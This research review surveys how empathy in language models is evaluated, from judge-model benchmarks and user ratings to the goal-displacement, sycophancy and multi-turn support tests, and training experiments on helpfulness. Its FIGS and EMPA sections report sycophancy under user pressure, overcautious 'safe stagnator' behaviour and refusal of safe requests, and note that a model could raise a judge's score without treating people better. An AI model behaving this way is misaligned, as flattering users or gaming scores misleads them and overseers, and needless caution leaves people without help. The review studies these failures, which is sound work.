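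Developers usually want to score what a model writes, and the cheapest way is to have another model judge it. On the public leaderboard EQ-Bench 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, judges how other models handle difficult role-plays. According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page, the benchmark has 45 scenarios, most with user messages written in advance for three turns. The user in these scenarios therefore can't respond to what the model has just said, whereas simulated users in some training experiments can.

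The judge scores the role-plays against a rubric. In a separate stage, it compares models in pairs to give each an Elo rating, a chess-style score that depends on which opponents a model has beaten. EQ-Bench's instructions show how developers can skip the comparisons if they only want the rubric score. The leaderboard lists empathy, warmth, insight, compliance and moralising separately, so readers can spot a model that is warm and compliant but has little insight. All of these scores come from one judge model. AttuneBench, a newer benchmark, reports scores based on human annotations separately from its judge's scores, and its model rankings change with the metric.

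*HEART* (2026) tested how well judge models can stand in for human raters. It used 300 emotional-support dialogues, 20 of them with deliberately resistant or hostile support seekers, and cut each one off before the supporter's last message. Three people and 16 models wrote that message for every dialogue. Human raters, who didn't know which replies came from models, chose the better of two replies. Judge models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families did the same task using a rubric covering five qualities, including whether a reply picks up on specific details of the conversation.

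Over 1,125 comparisons, the judges agreed with the human raters 78.7% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (79.5%). On emotionally ambiguous pairs, where the raters had reached no clear consensus, agreement between judges and people fell to 61.3%; chance would give about 50%. Where the judges and raters disagreed, the judges more often preferred warm but generic replies, such as saying that things sound really tough.

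A panel of judge models wouldn't necessarily correct this. The judges agreed with each other in 85.9% of comparisons, more often than they agreed with people, so they probably share some biases. Hippocratic AI also helped produce *HEART*, and its own model, Polaris 4.0, is second on the leaderboard. This is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but it matters less for the agreement figures.

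### Ratings from the person in the conversation

In *SENSE-7*, Suh and colleagues asked users to rate their own conversations with a chatbot, rather than having other people rate them. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company took real problems to the chatbot, from work assignments to conflicts with friends, producing 695 conversations. After each conversation, they graded every reply from very poor to very good, both overall and on the paper's seven observable parts of empathy. They could also mark empathy as irrelevant, and did so for more than half of the roughly 7,000 replies. A benchmark that grades every reply for empathy may therefore penalise models for lacking it where users consider it irrelevant.

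The users' comments mention things an outside coder could easily miss. One user, worried about several projects at once, received seven productivity tips and said they were overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and offered three more tips. A coder might count the apology as empathy, but the user called the empathy superficial. Another user felt heard because the chatbot remembered that they sometimes cut their dog's walks short, a remark with no emotional wording.

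Users who graded even one reply as poor rated the chatbot's empathy over the whole conversation an average of 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the model and the user's characteristics. An average over replies can therefore hide the failure that users care about most. Reply length had no significant effect on the ratings, although the four systems in the study ranged from about 650 to 1,830 characters per reply.

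The seven ratings rose and fell together so closely that they may all reflect one general impression of the conversation (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.94). Their average also correlated with users' reports that they had completed their task (0.62). Perhaps feeling understood helped people to get what they needed, or perhaps people who got what they needed gave the chatbot credit for understanding them. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot can be helpful without being empathetic would need a measure that separates the two. The participants also had fairly positive attitudes to AI, and they used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now very old models.

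These ratings are hard to predict from the text. Suh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full conversations and the definitions of the seven parts, and asked it to predict how empathetic the user had found the chatbot. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the users' ratings. It chose the correct level out of five in 48.7% of cases, but always answering "very good" would have been correct in 46.7%, because 314 of the 672 conversations belonged to that top level. Suh and colleagues present this as a feasibility test, and newer models may do better. Some of the gap will probably remain, because users' explanations often referred to expectations they had never typed.

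The person who receives a reply is the best judge of whether it feels empathetic, but not of whether it serves their interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people gave higher ratings to the model that made them less willing to repair a conflict. User ratings can therefore reward replies that don't serve the user's interests.

### What raters like, and which raters

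Models may be rated highly for empathy in large part because their replies follow a formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* breaks replies down into ten tactics, including paraphrasing, validation, advice, questions and self-disclosure. In its first study, people with a psychology background and three models replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. On average, readers rated the human replies 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20.

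The researchers then treated each reply as a string of letters, one for each tactic, and looked for a pattern that fitted as many replies as possible. The shortest version is

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

where X is an expression of emotion, P paraphrase, V validation, E encouragement, A advice and I information. A question mark makes an element optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the tactics in the brackets, in any order. A typical reply says it is sorry, restates the problem, calls the feelings understandable and moves on to advice. A longer version, with further rounds of reassurance and advice, matched 83 to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. In the replies from models that it matched, it accounted for 85 to 92% of the tactics.

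Since the researchers had built the pattern from those replies, they tested it on 1,000 new posts and three newer models. It matched 60 to 83% of the models' replies and only 6% of human ones. The human replies were now popular Reddit comments, and 68% of them described the commenter's own experience, which the pattern doesn't include. Part of the drop in the human match rate from 40% to 6% therefore reflects a change in who was writing. The study didn't vary the pattern while keeping everything else the same, so it hasn't shown that the pattern causes the high ratings.

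The models in the first study asked a question in only 1 to 11% of their replies, so most of those replies would score zero on EPITOME's explorations measure despite their high ratings. Rewarding the ratings in training would reinforce the formula, and rewarding EPITOME scores might only add a question to the end of it.

Empathy scores also depend on who the raters are. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) reanalysed more than 1,300 comparisons in which about 200 people chose between models' answers to emotional dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money that the person can't spare. The raters had filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy. Llama-3-70B came fifth of nine models overall but first or second among the more empathetic raters. The less empathetic raters put Qwen1.5-110B first or second. A council of 20 language models also preferred Qwen1.5-110B,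 while the human raters as a whole preferred Claude 3 Opus. A developer who used the council instead of people would have chosen a model that suited the less empathetic raters better.

Wang and colleagues also found large differences between British and American raters, but only 26 of the raters were American. They explain the differences by saying that the more empathetic country prefers a different style. This explanation is shaky because they treat the British as more empathetic in their discussion, although the Americans have higher empathy scores in their table.

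In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), 116 people rated replies to fictional people with post-traumatic stress disorder, and their preferences differed somewhat by age and education. Older adults preferred replies that validated the person's distress before offering support (p = .004), and people with graduate degrees preferred more emotionally layered replies in some scenarios. Gender made little difference. Because the study used only six scenarios, these results are more useful as a warning against relying on one kind of rater than as a guide to what older people want.

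### Choosing the more empathetic of two replies

Raters also use scales differently, so one person's 3 for empathy may be another's 5. Shi and colleagues found large differences of this kind, but they also found that people tend to agree on which of two replies to the same question is more empathetic. Their Empathy Preference Benchmark uses such comparisons to test automatic evaluators.

Some questions were about everyday troubles, and others had a correct answer. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a colder one of similar length and practical content, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and nobody saw more than one reply to the same question. The reply with the higher median rating in a pair counted as more empathetic, and the researchers checked how often each evaluator ranked the pair the same way.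 Overall agreement was 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.78 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for the SocioT warmth score, an existing automatic measure.

Those figures average two very different tasks. The table separates them and adds one of the small evaluators that Shi and colleagues trained, a classifier that learned from about 45,000 texts with human empathy ratings. It outperformed every other evaluator on the pairs of similar length, though two of their other small evaluators had higher averages across the two tasks.

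| Evaluator | Empathetic or colder reply, similar length | Empathetic or short neutral reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| Trained classifier | 60.7% | 90.7% | 75.7% |
| SocioT warmth score | 50.7% | 11.7% | 31.2% |

The judge models almost always rate a sympathetic paragraph as more empathetic than a curt answer. When the replies are similar in length and content, the judges match the human ordering only a little more than half the time. This somewhat understates their accuracy, because the analysis counts pairs with nearly equal human ratings as disagreements. On everyday questions, which are closest to emotional support, GPT-4o matched the human ordering 50.3% of the time.

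In some of the pairs, the two replies may be so similar in empathy that people could reasonably rate them about the same. In one pair, a user has packed all their cutlery and has nothing to eat a takeaway with. The empathetic reply expresses understanding of how frustrating this is. The supposedly colder one opens with "These things happen to everyone", which would probably count as validation in the template study, where the definition of that tactic includes reassuring people that their experience is normal.

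SocioT's low average comes almost entirely from the short replies. On pairs of similar length, it agreed with human judgments 50.7% of the time, not far behind GPT-4o. When a sympathetic reply was paired with a short neutral one, the short reply scored higher nearly nine times out of ten. The score is the logarithm of a ratio that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, computes from the text, with no correction for length. Higher values are supposed to mean warmer language. When Shi and colleagues tried it on a few isolated phrases, "Just OK." scored 0.187, and a sympathetic reply that ended with an offer to listen scored 0.091.

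SocioT was designed to measure warmth, so a poor result on empathy doesn't show that it measures warmth badly. But few people would find "Just OK." warmer than an offer to listen, so the effect of length is a problem for measuring warmth too, at least in very short texts without context.

Evaluators that agree on which of two replies is more empathetic may still score them on different scales. Shi and colleagues had several evaluators score the replies of an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B. The trained classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers converted GPT-4o's ratings to the same range. On everyday questions, the classifier's average was 0.82 and GPT-4o's was 0.65. On questions with a correct answer, the classifier's average rose slightly to 0.84, while GPT-4o's fell to 0.21. An empathy score of 0.8 therefore means little without the name of the evaluator and the kind of question.

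### Checks before a score becomes a reward

Newer instruments cover more than the single emotional ratings that Lahnala and colleagues criticised. They measure understanding as well as tone, use whole conversations and sometimes include the recipient's own assessment. None directly checks whether the model's guess about a person's thoughts was right. Psychologists do check this in research on empathic accuracy, by comparing an observer's guesses with the other person's own account. Researchers could do the same with chatbots by asking users, before they see the reply, to write down privately what they are feeling.

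Errors in an empathy score matter more in training than in a survey of models, because training reinforces them. A developer should run several checks before training a model on the score.

- Test the score on replies of similar length to the same message, and report that result separately. The replies that GRPO compares are often much alike, so a judge's 99% success against curt replies is less relevant than its 57 to 60% on closer pairs.
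- Move a reply to another person's message. If it keeps its score under a message that it doesn't fit, the score is measuring phrases.
- Change one quality at a time. Take a sympathetic reply and make it endorse a false claim, or remove its practical advice. The empathy score shouldn't rise in the first case, and if it doesn't fall in the second, the developer needs a separate reward for the advice.
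- Compare the score with recipients' own ratings, and check that it clearly beats a constant guess.
- Use raters of different ages, education and levels of empathy, and see whether the ranking of replies changes. They shouldn't know which replies came from a model, because the label alone can lower a rating.
- Train a model on the score, then ask new people to compare its replies with those of the original.

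A score can improve without people preferring the new replies. *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* scored five models on specificity, emotional reflection, affective word choice and diversity. Only emotional reflection, meaning that a reply acknowledges and mirrors feelings, had much room for improvement. Training with DPO to increase it raised the combined score, but human raters showed no reliable preference for the new replies. BN and colleagues found a similar result when they measured how closely small models' replies resembled reference replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fine-tuning increased the resemblance, yet people gave the untuned model the higher average rating in 26 of 48 comparisons.

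## Tests of released models: warmth without help and help without warmth

A high empathy score doesn't mean the person got what they needed. Three benchmarks from 2026 compare released models' sympathy with their practical help, honesty under pressure, and progress over a whole conversation. The results include responses that are warm but unhelpful and others that are helpful but lack warmth, sometimes from the same model.

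### What remains when the sympathy is removed

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Dean Ariel and Guy Laban present the Goal Displacement Benchmark, a set of 230 short messages to a chatbot. They sorted the messages by whether they contain a hard constraint, meaning a fact that makes the obvious answer wrong, and whether they express distress. Some of the messages classed as distress share good news or nostalgia.

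| | No distress | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| No hard constraint | Plain question (65 messages): someone has deleted their photo library by accident | Support-only message (35): a colleague took credit for the user's idea, and the user wants to vent |
| Hard constraint | Blocked plan (65): a 62-year-old wants to become an airline pilot | Mixed case (65): someone with newly diagnosed type 1 diabetes is scared and has no insurance |

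Ariel and Laban expected goal displacement in the blocked plans and the mixed cases, which they call traps. A model might cheer on the would-be pilot without mentioning that airline pilots must retire at 65, or comfort the person with diabetes without explaining how to get insulin. They looked for reverse displacement in the support-only messages.

To score a reply, a rater ignores every sentence that only comforts or encourages, and judges what remains. The reply scores 0 or 1 for severity if the remainder is a complete answer, 2 if it is thin, and 3 if almost nothing is left. The scoring guide includes a sample reply to the diabetes message, whose writer doesn't know how to pay for insulin. The reply calls the diagnosis overwhelming, praises the diabetes community, calls the user's feelings valid and advises taking one day at a time. Without those sentences, it says only that "there are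 programs out there" and doesn't name any, so it scores 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reply to the same message also opened with sympathy, but then named an insulin that Walmart sells without a prescription for about $25 a vial, and manufacturers' schemes that limit the cost. It scores 0 because the answer is complete without the sympathy.

A score of 0 doesn't mean a reply is good. Raters flag factual errors separately, so confident but wrong advice can score 0. A reply with no sympathy can also score 0 if its advice is complete.

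For support-only messages, raters instead remove the advice and look for a real emotional response in what remains. When someone wrote about finding their old dissertation while moving house, Nemotron, an open model, replied with a list of next steps, including turning it into a publication. Both raters gave that reply the highest severity score.

Ariel and Laban collected replies from 18 models in March and April 2026, one reply per message. They scored all 4,134 replies themselves without knowing which model had written them, and counted a reply as displaced if their average severity score was at least 2. The trap rate is the share of displaced replies across the 130 blocked plans and mixed cases. These are some of the results:

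| Model | Blocked plans | Mixed cases | Trap rate | Reverse displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.5% | 53.8% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 12.3% | 32.3% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 3.1% | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 20.0% | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3 8B had the highest trap rate of all 18 models, and Mistral 7B had the highest rate of reverse displacement. DeepSeek-V3 always gave practical help when people needed it, but also gave advice to almost a quarter of those who only wanted support. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided both failures, so reducing one doesn't have to increase the other. Only 0.7% of all replies to plain questions were displaced.

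Larger open models did better on the traps than on support. The rate on mixed cases was 33.3% for models with up to 8 billion parameters and 15.4% for those with 32 billion or more. Reverse displacement differed less, at 31.7% in the small models and 25.7% in the large ones.

The blocked plans are weaker evidence about empathy than the mixed cases. GPT-4o-mini gave the would-be pilot ten practical steps and didn't mention the retirement age. Both raters gave this reply a 3, although the steps offer advice rather than comfort and most would remain after the deletion test. The scoring guide gives only a 1 to a similar reply that recommends cryptocurrencies to someone with expensive credit-card debt, because its main fault is ignoring an obstacle. GPT-4o-mini's high trap rate comes mostly from blocked plans, so it may reflect uncritical encouragement more than sympathy displacing help.

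Ariel and Laban also compared trap rates with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. Across the 15 models with a rating, the rank correlation was −0.706, so the models that people preferred tended to displace less. GPT-4o, however, was among the higher-rated models despite its trap rate of 17.0%. If voters mainly rewarded comfort, we would expect a positive correlation. But people also vote on code, mathematics and much else, and stronger models tend to do better on everything, so we can't infer from the correlation which reply a frightened person would vote for.

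A further test suggests that displacement is different from sycophancy. Two raters scored 80 replies to requests that contained a hidden obstacle but no social pressure. They judged 28 replies sycophantic and six displaced, with three in both groups. Most of the sycophantic replies therefore still gave real help. Six displaced replies are too few to show that the two failures are unrelated, and the two tended to occur together when users pleaded for agreement.

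The benchmark depends heavily on Ariel and Laban's judgment. They wrote the messages, decided what each user's goal was and scored the replies. Two outside raters scored 191 of the replies, and their average severity scores agreed well with Ariel and Laban's (weighted kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So other people can apply the rubric, but they might have chosen different messages or goals. Ariel and Laban also redesigned any message that didn't produce displacement in at least one leading model, so their rates probably overstate how often it happens in ordinary use.

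The rates also depend on how the scores are combined. If a severity score of 2 from either author had been enough to count a reply as displacement, the overall rate would have been 15.5% instead of 7.8%, although the models' ranking would have changed little. The reverse displacement rates are based on few replies. Mistral 7B's 41.9% is 13 of 31 replies, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 59%.

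### OLMo-2 before and after preference training

Ariel and Laban gave all 230 messages to three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model from OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has published the model as it was after pre-training, after SFT and after DPO, which makes it possible to compare the stages of training. Scores of finished models alone don't allow that comparison.

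| Stage | Blocked plans | Mixed cases | Plain questions | Reverse displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 9.2% | 52.3% | 13.8% | 91.4% |
| After SFT | 4.6% | 52.3% | 13.8% | 31.4% |
| After DPO | 1.5% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 34.3% |

On the mixed cases, displacement fell from 34 of 65 replies after SFT to 9 after DPO. It should have risen if preference training taught models to comfort people instead of helping them, so this result counts against a simple claim that preference training harms empathetic help.

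This doesn't show that DPO made the model more empathetic, because a curt but complete answer passes the deletion test. DPO could have lowered the rate by making replies more practical and colder. The support-only messages are a partial check, because a model that had only learned to give more advice should also have given more to people who wanted none. Reverse displacement went from 11 to 12 of 35 replies, so there is no sign of a large shift towards advice, but the model didn't get better at recognising when someone only wanted support.

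The identical rates before and after SFT also need care, because they may reflect different failures. The pre-trained model often produced incoherent text, which can fail the deletion test without containing any comfort. After SFT, the model wrote proper replies.

Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored the OLMo-2 replies. On the main benchmark, their severity scores had agreed only moderately with the outside raters' scores (0.49). Ariel and Laban therefore scored 25 replies from each stage themselves, and counted six as displaced after pre-training, eight after SFT and one after DPO. They had used GPT-4.1's scores to balance this sample, so the counts aren't estimates of the true rates, but they also show an improvement after DPO.

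Another open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, improved by a similar amount on mixed cases, from 46.2% before post-training to 12.3% after, though its published versions don't separate the stages of post-training. Neither comparison includes a control model trained on preferences for some other quality, so other preference data might have produced a similar improvement.

### Staying honest without going cold

A reply can be sympathetic and practical and still tell the user something false. Many sycophancy tests check for this, but some count any acknowledgement of the user's feelings against the model, so a model can improve its score by becoming cold. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, call that outcome the paternalism trap. To avoid rewarding it, they score sycophancy separately from what they call Calibrated Validation.

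The main example is a frustrated team lead whose colleague has missed a deadline. The team lead suspects that the delay was deliberate and wants a draft complaint to review before deciding whether to send it. Seven rules cover sycophancy. For example, the model shouldn't call the delay deliberate just because the team lead insists, but should change its view if the team lead produces a message in which the colleague admits it.

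Calibrated Validation has three rules. The model should acknowledge what the user shared, here the frustration. It should describe the user's experience accurately, without calling a frustrated person traumatised. It should leave personal decisions to the user, including whether to send the complaint. A model can do all this while maintaining that nobody has shown that the delay was deliberate.

The judge for this measure ignores the warm words in a reply and assesses whether the rest still addresses the person who shared those feelings. A stock apology followed by edits that anyone could have received would probably fail. The measure complements Ariel and Laban's deletion test, which checks whether a reply offers practical help apart from sympathy.

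Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios with the help of language models, 390 to test sycophancy and 110 to test validation. In each conversation, a simulated user sends five messages, adapts to the model's replies and often presses for a particular answer. A judge model then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 4, and any score above 1 is a failure. Of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed most of them.

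They tested eight recent models with an ordinary baseline prompt and with a factual prompt that told the model to put accuracy first and keep a neutral tone. For four of the models they added a combined prompt. It kept the instructions about holding a position under pressure, but asked for warmth in proportion to the situation and for recognition of what the user had disclosed. These are the failure rates for two of the models:

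| Model and measure | Baseline prompt | Combined prompt | Factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 24.9% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, validation | 5.5% | 0.9% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6-Astra, validation | 0.9% | 0.9% or less | 15.5% |

The combined prompt removed most of Gemini's sycophancy without any measured loss of validation. Validation failures fell from six conversations out of 110 to one, but such rates varied by 4 to 11 percentage points between runs with the same settings, so the drop could be noise. The factual prompt cut sycophancy by a further 17.5 points but raised validation failures to 46. Across all eight models, about half of the validation failures under the factual prompt were severe, while 93% of the remaining sycophancy was mild.

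Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest a narrower trade-off between honesty and support than the consistent one they describe. The combined prompt changed only Gemini's instructions, so the model must already have been able to write replies that were more honest and no less attentive than its baseline replies. The combined and factual prompts do conflict, since each does better on one measure and worse on the other. But a test of one handwritten prompt can't rule out that better training would remove the conflict.

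The comparison between models suggests the same conclusion. With the baseline prompt, Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate (26.2%) and by far the highest rate of validation failures (26.4%). GPT-6-Astra resisted pressure almost as well, but had a validation failure in only one of 110 conversations.

Some of the coldness under the factual prompt is expected because the prompt asked for a neutral tone. However, a three-sentence prompt about accuracy also increased validation failures in three of the four models that received it. In two of them, failures increased even when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth. An instruction to be accurate therefore seems to be enough to make some models colder.

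The combined prompt probably looks better here than it would elsewhere, because Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it by hand against the judge's rules. They present it as a demonstration of what targeted prompting can achieve on this benchmark. The scenarios are also harder than a random selection would be. The team built two candidates for each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept the one it failed. This raises the failure rates, especially for DeepSeek.

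The judge's scores agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other, with weighted kappas of 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for validation on held-out conversations. But the users were simulated, so no one could report whether they felt acknowledged. The tested models failed validation more often when a stronger model played the user. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using the judge as a reward, since a model could learn to score higher on the judge's ten rules without treating people any better.

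### Soothing that goes nowhere

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations to test whether a model's support helps the user over time, since a comforting reply that works once may be useless by the fifth time. Its 30 simulated users each have a personality, a life history, a current crisis and particular emotional needs. Half of them resist generic comfort such as "I understand how you feel".

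A judge model tracks three things that the user lacks: an understanding of the problem (cognitive), a sense of being accepted (affective) and a sense of being able to act (proactive). As the conversation proceeds, it rates the model's progress on each from −2 to +2. Progress earns more credit where the user's need is greater. If the remaining shortfalls are c, a and p, and the model's progress on them is Δc, Δa and Δp, then

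credit = (c·Δc + a·Δa + p·Δp) / √(c² + a² + p²)

Suppose the shortfalls are 2 in understanding, 6 in acceptance and 3 in the ability to act, so the denominator is 7. (These numbers are invented and smaller than the real ones.) A comforting reply that gains 2 on acceptance scores 12/7, or about 1.7. Premature advice that gains 2 on the ability to act but loses 1 on acceptance scores (−6 + 6)/7 = 0. Three such comforting replies remove the acceptance shortfall, so a fourth scores nothing. To score again, the model has to help the person understand the problem or do something about it.

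The composite score gives 40% of the weight to outcome, 20% to efficiency and 40% to stability. Outcome covers how far the shortfalls shrank and how much total credit the model earned. Efficiency covers credit per turn and how direct the route was. Stability covers how consistently the model moved in the right direction and how often it did harm. Some component scores can exceed 100. The averages below come from the published components.

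| Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 113.0 | 121.4 | 94.3 | 107.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 104.1 | 103.5 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Seed 2.0 | 104.1 | 59.9 | 85.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 23.2 | 41.3 | 33.7 |

Seed 2.0 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the same outcome score, but Seed 2.0 was much less efficient. Zhang and colleagues class it as one of six "safe stagnators" among the 16 ranked models. These models rarely did harm, but they kept validating the user's feelings without helping them understand the problem or act on it. Some conversations reached the turn limit before anything was resolved.

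The same group of models could also turn to action too early. Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2 scored 15 to 25 points lower in the hardest emotional scenarios than in easier ones, and Zhang and colleagues report that such models tended to encourage action before the user felt understood, which provoked resistance. The problem was therefore poor timing as much as too much comfort, and rewarding more warmth or more advice wouldn't fix the timing.

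Zhang and colleagues suggest that preference training is partly to blame because it can give too much weight to how helpful a reply seems in the short term. This could happen if raters judge replies one at a time, because a soothing reply may look best at every turn and no rater sees that it is the fifth in a row. But they didn't train a model or compare stages of training to test this explanation, and the models at the top of their ranking have presumably been through preference training too. They also suggest that safety training makes models avoid any intervention that might go wrong. The scores fit both explanations, and we can't use the OLMo-2 results to choose between them because those results cover only first replies.

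Zhang and colleagues tested the score by replacing 98 replies with emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The full score fell in 81.6% of cases, while a simpler score that measured only the strength of a reply rose on average. Warm wording is therefore less likely to inflate the full score.

However, language models played the user, controlled the course of the conversation and judged it, and the only human check was a small supplementary review. Judge models can share a bias towards warm but generic replies, as HEART found, and a simulated user may not be comforted or annoyed by the same things as a real one. The ranking is also a poor guide to everyday conversations because it is based on 30 deliberately difficult scenarios.

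The scoring also assumes that good support moves people forward. To exclude passive listening, Zhang and colleagues don't count a conversation as a success if the user recovers while the model does little. Vafafar and colleagues, who think empathy sometimes means saying less, might consider some of those conversations good support, and so might the user whose colleague took credit for their idea. Training a model to raise this score could increase reverse displacement.

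### Why differences between models don't identify a cause

OpenAI's GPT-4o had a trap rate of 17.0%, and its successor GPT-5.4 had 0%. We can't tell whether better preference training caused the drop, because OpenAI could also have changed the model's size, pre-training data, example replies and safety rules, and it doesn't publish the intermediate versions. Comparisons between companies involve even more unknown differences.

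Changing the prompt avoids this problem because the model stays the same. It can reveal an ability that the model doesn't normally use, as it did with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not why the model doesn't use it.

Only the OLMo-2 comparison follows one model through training, and it measures displaced help but not expressed empathy. Since the three versions are public, researchers could also score the same replies for Calibrated Validation. If validation failures rose after DPO while displacement fell, preference training would have made the model more useful to distressed people but less attentive to them.

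## Experiments that train for helpfulness and measure what is lost

Very few experiments directly test whether training for helpfulness reduces empathy. A good one would start with a model empathetic enough for a decline to be detectable, measure its empathy before and after training, and compare it with a control copy trained on something unrelated, such as correct code. Researchers would repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. People with real problems would then rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

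The evidence is partial and mixed. OLMo-2 was less likely to leave out practical help after preference training, and in one RL experiment a general-purpose reward model raised empathy scores. The main evidence of a loss concerns compassion for animals.

### A compassionate model trained to be helpful

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, came closest to the ideal design. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. For SFT, they trained one copy on 5,000 general instructions and replies from the Dolly dataset and another, with identical settings, on 5,000 coding examples. For GRPO, they trained one copy on 1,500 general prompts and another on 1,500 coding prompts.

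A judge model then scored replies on two benchmarks. ANIMA contains questions whose answers could affect animals, and replies score higher if they recognise an animal's sentience or try to limit harm to it. MORU covers moral uncertainty more broadly, including dilemmas about people, AI systems and unfamiliar forms of life.

| Model | ANIMA, English | MORU, English | MORU, three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
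| Before post-training | 60.2% | 58.0% | not tested |
| Helpfulness SFT | 35.7% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| Coding SFT | 65.2% | 71.9% | 51.2% |
| Helpfulness GRPO | 15.4% | not tested | 28.0% |
| Coding GRPO | 30.3% | not tested | 25.9% |

Helpfulness SFT cut the ANIMA score by 24.5 points. The score rose slightly after coding SFT, but that rise could be chance. The gap between the two copies was almost as large on 84 non-English questions, although all the training data was in English.

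GRPO lowered both scores. The coding copy lost 30 points and the helpfulness copy 45, so two thirds of the fall also occurred in the control. The two copies also learned from different reward models, which could explain some or all of the remaining 15 points. (Earlier versions of the paper gave the GRPO scores as 18.7% and 32.0%, averaged differently over slightly different questions.)

The MORU results varied between runs. In the English-only run, the coding SFT copy beat the helpfulness copy by 25.5 points. In the run with English, Malay and Hindi questions, the overall gap disappeared. Seawell and colleagues attribute this mainly to the Hindi questions, because the coding copy answered more of them in Hindi and its Hindi was poor. But the gap on the English questions in that run was only 2.8 points and wasn't statistically significant. Poor Hindi can't explain that, so the 25.5-point gap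 needs replication.

Neither benchmark measures empathy with the user. In one ANIMA question, a farmer asks how to manage a herd of wild horses. The copy trained for helpfulness recommended culling and fencing, with advice on permits and costs, and scored 0%. The copy trained on coding also suggested culling but mentioned humane methods, fertility control and rehoming, and scored 100%. The score reflects concern for the horses and would be the same even if the model had badly misjudged the farmer's worries.

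There is some evidence that compassion for animals and compassion for people are related in language models. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), models trained on texts about animal welfare showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on texts about urban density, although the animal texts never mentioned humans. A model that loses compassion for animals might therefore also lose some compassion for people, but compassion for people isn't the same as understanding the person in the conversation.

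A few MORU questions come closer to testing empathy. In one, a user wonders whether to support a colleague whom everyone blames for losing a client. The coding copy suggested listening to the colleague and acknowledging the team's anger. The helpfulness copy produced near-gibberish about "overjustification-rationalized-overconcern", which is neither empathetic nor helpful. The helpfulness copy was trained on Dolly, which is known to contain errors and badly written replies, and it also did much worse on ANIMA's control questions (22%, down from 56%). Some of the apparent loss of compassion is therefore probably a general loss of ability.

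Better helpfulness data might therefore do less damage. Training a third copy of the model on mathematics or random web text would show whether helpfulness training is unusually harmful or training on code is unusually safe.

### How two objectives interfere inside a reward model

Seawell and colleagues suspect that helpfulness and compassion compete for the same parts of a model, but they didn't look inside one. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked inside models to study the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences that Anthropic had divided into helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained a third of the models on the helpfulness comparisons, a third on the harmlessness comparisons and a third on both.

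The table gives the share of test items on which each type of model scored the better reply highest.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Answering safe requests that sound dangerous | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Preferring a reply that follows the instruction to one that only looks good | 22.8% | 64.7% | 22.3% |

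The combined models scored between the specialists on the first two tests and no better than the helpfulness models on the third. Of the items that at least one specialist got right, the combined models got only about 62% right across the harmlessness tests and 57% across the helpfulness tests. Even when they ranked replies correctly, their scores were closer to zero, which would give RL a weaker signal.

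The harmlessness models chose the worse reply on most ordinary instruction-following tests, so their results in the third row may reflect a bias against elaborate replies rather than better judgment from harmlessness training. Such a bias would lead to the right choice whenever the elaborate reply was the wrong one.

To explain the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova listed the most active neurons for each objective. Nearly half the neurons were on both lists, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons on only one list lowered accuracy by little more than a point.

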